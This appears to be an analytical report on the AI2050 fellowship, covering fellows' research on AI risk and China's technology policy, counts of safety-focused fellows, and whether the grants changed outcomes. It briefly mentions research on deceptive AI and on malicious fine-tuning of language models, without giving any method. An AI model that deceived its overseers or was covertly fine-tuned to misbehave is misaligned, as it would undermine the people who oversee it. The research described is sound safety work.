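Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. In her view, this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and she proposes computer simulations to test the idea. She doesn't estimate where the thresholds lie, so regulators can't use the paper to judge how close society is to one. For decisive risks, she suggests central oversight of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she suggests that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much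 as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

The paper's acknowledgements don't mention AI2050, and a first version appeared in January 2024, two months before Schmidt Sciences announced Kasirzadeh's fellowship. Other philosophers have used the distinction. Vredenburgh draws heavily on it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that another account of how humanity might survive AI considers too few ways for a threat to develop. There is no evidence that the work has affected law or company policy, though Kasirzadeh could influence them as a part-time researcher at Google DeepMind and a member of a World Economic Forum council on AGI.

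### Ding: why spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by spreading it through their economies. The usual theory gives more weight to dominating new, fast-growing industries, where early leaders can earn monopoly profits. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. Their main economic benefits can take decades to appear, and they go to the country that adopts the technology most widely, even if another country invented it.

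In Ding's account, the main requirement is a broad base of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, because a few brilliant inventors can't do this for a whole economy. British mechanics' institutes trained such people through evening lectures in the First Industrial Revolution, as universities did through computer science degrees in the computer age.

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, tests the theory on three historical cases:

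| Period | Strength in new industries | What spread widely | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain, in textiles and steam engines | Mechanisation, across British industry | Britain led |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, across US industry | The US overtook Britain |
| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics | Computers, across the US economy | The US kept its lead |

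Britain was strong both in the new industries and in spreading machinery, so the first case does little to distinguish the theories. Germany and Japan are better tests because both did well in the industries that the usual theory treats as decisive, yet neither became the leading economy. Ding also examines whether, across a larger set of countries, those that trained more software engineers adopted computers more widely.

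Under this theory, the United States has an advantage over China in AI because more of its universities can train competent AI engineers. In a CSIS conversation, *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding advises Washington to concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to advanced technology. That would mean training more AI engineers and helping smaller businesses use AI. Ding also opposes shutting out Chinese students, who add to the supply of American engineers.

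*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects five scholars' reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang offers a simpler explanation for why Japan didn't overtake the United States, which is that it had too few people. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the US economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy reached 71% the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's now. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but it only partly answers Kang, because a country with half as many people needs twice the output per person to draw level. That would have been extremely hard for Japan even if it had adopted computers as widely as the United States did.

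Daniel Drezner's objection matters more for AI policy. If people can recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy, the theory explains the past but gives governments little guidance. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many fields of technology appear in the patents that mention an invention. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. Ding's reply leaves this question open, and it could be a serious problem for the theory, because if AI systems can adapt AI to each business, the number of trained engineers may no longer limit how fast AI spreads.

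Drezner notes that Ding's conclusion contradicts the claims of Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote a 2020 paper on whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy. AI2050 has therefore supported a researcher who disagrees with Schmidt, its co-chair, on a subject close to the programme's interests. But it didn't fund the original argument, which Ding (2021) set out in a doctoral thesis at Oxford. There is no evidence that the argument has changed US policy, and in the 2025 reply Ding complains that policymakers are still fixated on keeping advanced technology from reaching China.

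### Ding's AI2050 project: what China's safety record suggests for AI

Jeffrey Ding's AI2050-funded project is about cooperation on safety. Many researchers expect AI accidents to be especially likely in China, because autocratic governments suppress bad news and face little public scrutiny. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Jeffrey Ding 2023 Early Career Fellow*, Ding is testing this view against the history of other hazardous technologies, including nuclear power, where international cooperation helped China improve its safety rules.

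In a 2025 interview with Schmidt Sciences, Ding says that China has a remarkable safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India make flying safer, it pointed to China as a model. Ding's early explanation is that international industry associations deserve much of the credit. One airline's crash can damage the reputation of every airline, so companies have a reason to help the weakest improve. They share accident and performance data privately and put pressure on those that do badly.

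China also found its own way to make people report mistakes. The United States encourages aviation staff to report problems by protecting those who do. In China, fear of punishment kept people quiet, and Ding's first interviews suggest the authorities responded by imposing heavier punishments for failing to report. If that is right, countries could agree on a safety standard without adopting the same methods or political system.

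These findings are initial. Ding thinks that private pressure works better than public criticism in some of these industries, but the secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check without the companies' data. AI companies also may not share a reputation the way airlines do, since customers might respond to one developer's accident by switching to a competitor. Ding points out that nuclear operators formed their world association only after Chernobyl, and that AI has had no comparable accident to push companies into cooperating. The interview is the only product that Schmidt Sciences lists for the project, and there is no evidence yet that governments or AI companies have used the findings.

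## How much of the fellowship goes to safety, and what the money can be credited with

At least seven of the 97 Early Career Fellows work on safety or governance, counting only projects on alignment, control, catastrophic misuse and the governance of frontier systems. A broader count that adds robustness, privacy, explainability, fairness and responsible deployment includes at least 25 fellows, or about a quarter of the fellowship.

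| Cohort | Narrow count | Added by the broad count | Broad total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hadfield-Menell | Fazelpour, Raghunathan, Baobao Zhang, Huan Zhang | 5 of 15 |
| 2023 | Ding, Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, Steinhardt | Finn, Lakkaraju, Papernot | 7 of 19 |
| 2024 | none identified | Koh, Wong, Xiao | 3 of 20 |
| 2025 | none identified | Gleave, Goel, Jaques, Schroeder de Witt | 4 of 21 |
| 2026 | Abdelnabi, Bajcsy | Andriushchenko, Fried, Perdomo, Tramèr | 6 of 22 |
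| All | 7 | 18 | 25 of 97 |

Both totals are minimums because they cover only 30 fellows: the 25 in the table and five who work mainly on other things (Connor Coley, Tri Dao, Melanie Weber, Akari Asai and Chris Maddison). Some of the other 67 probably belong in the broad count too. The 30 lean heavily towards safety, so it would be wrong to assume the rest divide in the same proportions.

### How the count treats borderline cases

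AI2050's website labels fellows' projects by hard problem. "Assurance" refers to problem 2, "Alignment" to problem 3 and "Geopolitics" to problem 8, so the "Responsibility" label on Juan Carlos Perdomo's profile may well refer to problem 7 alone rather than the whole heading.

The labels are a useful check but a poor basis for a count. Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Papernot* lists his hard problem as Geopolitics, although his field is the security and privacy of machine learning. Schmidt Sciences has also changed some labels: an older version of its *Sina Fazelpour* gave his hard problem as the whole Capabilities heading, and the current version gives Assurance. The table therefore classifies fellows by project description first and label second. Fellows classified by their general field appear only in the broad count. This probably makes the narrow count too low for 2025, because it excludes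 Adam Gleave, who runs an AI safety organisation.

Chelsea Finn's project addresses a common problem: models often fail when patterns in their training data don't hold in new situations. She wants to find a model's "misconceptions" and correct them with small amounts of targeted information, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Chelsea Finn*. This is robustness research, labelled Assurance. It counts in the broad total but not the narrow one because it aims to fix ordinary errors, not to keep control of a powerful system.

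Hima Lakkaraju works on interpretability, fairness, privacy and robustness, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Hima Lakkaraju*, so she also belongs in the broad count. Dan Hendrycks's project is a kind of interpretability research too, but it belongs in the narrow count because Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks* says it might, for example, make a deceptive AI more truthful.

Perdomo's project covers public decisions such as which patients a doctor screens and which students get extra tutoring. The broad definition includes fairness and responsible deployment, so his project counts, though many safety researchers would call it public policy. Cases like his are probably the first to remove if the broad count seems too generous.

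Of the two political scientists, only Jeffrey Ding is in the narrow count, because his project on international cooperation to prevent AI accidents is close enough to frontier governance. Baobao Zhang's assembly dealt with systems that use health records, faces and administrative data, so it appears only in the broad count. Akari Asai is in neither count because the purpose of her AI agents is to help scientists make discoveries, although Kohlhaas reports that they will evaluate scientific claims against evidence, which requires reliability.

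### What the safety work costs

The five fellows in the narrow count for 2022 and 2023 could each receive up to $300,000, so together they received at most $1.5 million, or 16% of the $9.5 million allocated to those two cohorts. For the 12 fellows in the broad count, the maximum is $3.6 million, or 38%. The real sums are probably a little lower, since neither cohort's budget was large enough to give every fellow the maximum.

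Some unclassified fellows might also belong in the narrow figure, most likely the philosophers Karina Vold, John Zerilli and Linda Eggert. If all three had projects on alignment or frontier governance, the maximum would rise to $2.4 million, a quarter of the early money.

Schmidt Sciences spends more on safety through a separate programme. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects that February, an average of about $370,000 each if they share the full $10 million. The recipients are to develop technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. OpenAI provides access to its models, and the Center for AI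 Safety, which Hendrycks runs, provides computing power.

That round was worth more than six times the maximum total for the five fellows in the narrow count. Schmidt Sciences also promised further calls for proposals, and in 2026 it issued one on the science of trustworthy AI. AI2050's early career awards are therefore a poor guide to how much the Schmidts give to AI safety. The comparison also leaves out AI2050's Senior Fellows, such as Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, who is looking for ways to limit the probability of rare but dangerous behaviour that testing may miss.

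AI2050's breadth is easier to defend because safety researchers can also apply to the separate programme. But it is harder to say what AI2050 adds for a researcher who could compete for either grant. The strongest case for AI2050 is that it will support people whose work doesn't fit a technical call, such as Zhang and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

### Transluce, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI

The grant did not necessarily pay for everything a fellow achieved, and another funder might have paid for the work it did support. Three organisations led by safety fellows show how much this matters.

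Steinhardt co-founded Transluce seven months after his fellowship was announced. A Schmidt Sciences release cites Transluce as an early career fellow's achievement. It also mentions World Labs and Liquid AI, companies that Senior Fellows Fei-Fei Li and Daniela Rus helped start. The release doesn't claim that AI2050 paid for any of the three, though a reader could easily get that impression.

There is some reason to think the award helped. Steinhardt's project was to build AI systems that explain other systems' behaviour and failures, with ways to check the explanations without trusting the AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. Transluce's first tools did something very similar. However, the only product listed for the project is a 2024 paper, *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, about the risks of letting customers train a company's language model further. Steinhardt wrote it with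 five others, including Nika Haghtalab, another 2023 fellow. Schmidt Sciences links Transluce to Steinhardt but not to the project.

The award's size also limits how much credit it can get. At $150,000 a year or less, it would cover only a small part of the cost of a laboratory with its own research staff, so most of Transluce's money must have come from elsewhere. Steinhardt already had a record in this research and had worked at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, so he would have had a good chance of raising money without AI2050. The fellowship may have made the laboratory's early research easier, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

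The Center for AI Safety is a clearer case because it was active well before Schmidt Sciences announced Hendrycks's award in March 2024. Its *CAIS Field Building* lists a workshop and a competition that the centre ran in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reported in 2023 that the centre had more than a dozen employees and had published a widely covered statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that May. Even if the award began some months before it was announced, it can't explain the centre's founding or its growth to that size, and $150,000 a year couldn't pay a dozen salaries.

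Hendrycks had also received a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences. AI2050 can more plausibly be credited with some of his later work on representation engineering, the subject of the funded project, though the circuit breakers paper names no funder.

Gleave was already running FAR.AI when it published *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). His three-year project is only about a year old. AI2050 may eventually deserve credit for some of FAR.AI's research, but not for the organization's existence or for anything it did before the award.

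### Would the work have happened anyway?

The best argument for the fellowship is that a modest grant can do more at the start of a career than a larger one later. A new professor has few results to show a conventional review panel, and a project that combines philosophy with computer science may have no obvious panel. If the grant leaves researchers free to choose their methods, they can try something that might fail, then use early results to raise larger sums.

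Among the safety and governance fellows' projects, Zhang's assembly is probably the best example of work the fellowship may have made possible. The assembly mainly produced a set of opinions, and Zhang later called for federal funding of more assemblies, which suggests that ordinary research grants were not providing enough for them. If AI2050 paid for the event, it may well not have happened without that money. The argument is weaker for Steinhardt or Hendrycks, whose technical research had more potential funders.

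Three of the 15 fellows whom Schmidt Futures (2022) announced were postdocs, and all three now have permanent-track university posts. Gissella Bejarano and Huan Zhang are assistant professors, and Elizaveta Semenova is a lecturer. These outcomes also look encouraging, but researchers strong enough to win a fellowship might have found such jobs anyway, and three people are too few to show an effect.

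The opposing argument is that AI2050 mostly picks people whom others have already picked. Of the 60 fellows in the next three cohorts, Schmidt Sciences lists only three as postdocs or research fellows. Nearly all the rest had or had been offered faculty posts, so they had already come through very competitive hiring. The range of institutions also seems to have widened slowly. Schmidt Sciences counted 71 fellows on both tracks at 37 institutions in December 2024. A year later, the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025) put the total at 99 fellows and 42 institutions, a net increase of 28 people but only five institutions.

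Many fellows have other support. Surbhi Goel, a 2025 fellow who studies why conversational AI fails, has a Sloan Research Fellowship and awards from Amazon and JP Morgan. Schmidt Sciences' *Surbhi Goel* also lists grants from the NSF, the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Microsoft Research. Finn has a Sloan Fellowship and the NSF's main award for junior faculty. Connections between fellows also suggest that the programme draws on an established network. Hendrycks's doctoral advisers were Steinhardt, who joined AI2050 in the same cohort, and Dawn Song, who became a Senior Fellow in 2025.

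This evidence shows that the fellows could attract funding, but not necessarily that their projects could. A researcher with five grants may still have an idea that none of them will pay for. Some of the other awards may have come after AI2050's, and perhaps because of it. Still, extra money usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. For the best-supported technical fellows, the fellowship most likely sped up or expanded some work that would have happened anyway.

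### How Schmidt Sciences could measure the effect

AI2050 has a publications page, and Schmidt Sciences promotes a 2025 Impact Report on its website. Documents like these can show what fellows produced, but finding out what they would have done without the money requires comparing them with similar researchers who didn't receive an award.

Even the lists of products on fellows' profiles are incomplete. The lists for the four people labelled Alignment in the table (Hadfield-Menell, Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh and Steinhardt) contain one paper and one interview in total. The profiles of Hendrycks and Kasirzadeh list no products, although Schmidt Sciences has published interviews with both. A short list is therefore weak evidence that a project produced little.

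Schmidt Sciences does seem to want better evidence. It advertised for an AI2050 associate whose duties would include setting up systems to analyse the programme's "effectiveness and impact" with metrics, following the progress of funded projects and helping to write annual reports. The plan to set up such systems suggests that AI2050 lacked adequate ones at the time.

Outsiders can't make this comparison because nominations are closed, but Schmidt Sciences could. It knows which nominees came close to winning, and it could ask them several years later, at little cost, whether they had carried out the projects they proposed. If most had found the money elsewhere, that would suggest AI2050 funds work that would happen anyway. If most had dropped their projects, there would be a much stronger case for crediting the fellowship with its fellows' results. With only about 20 awards a year, the comparison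 could miss a small effect, and it would be even less reliable for safety fellows alone.
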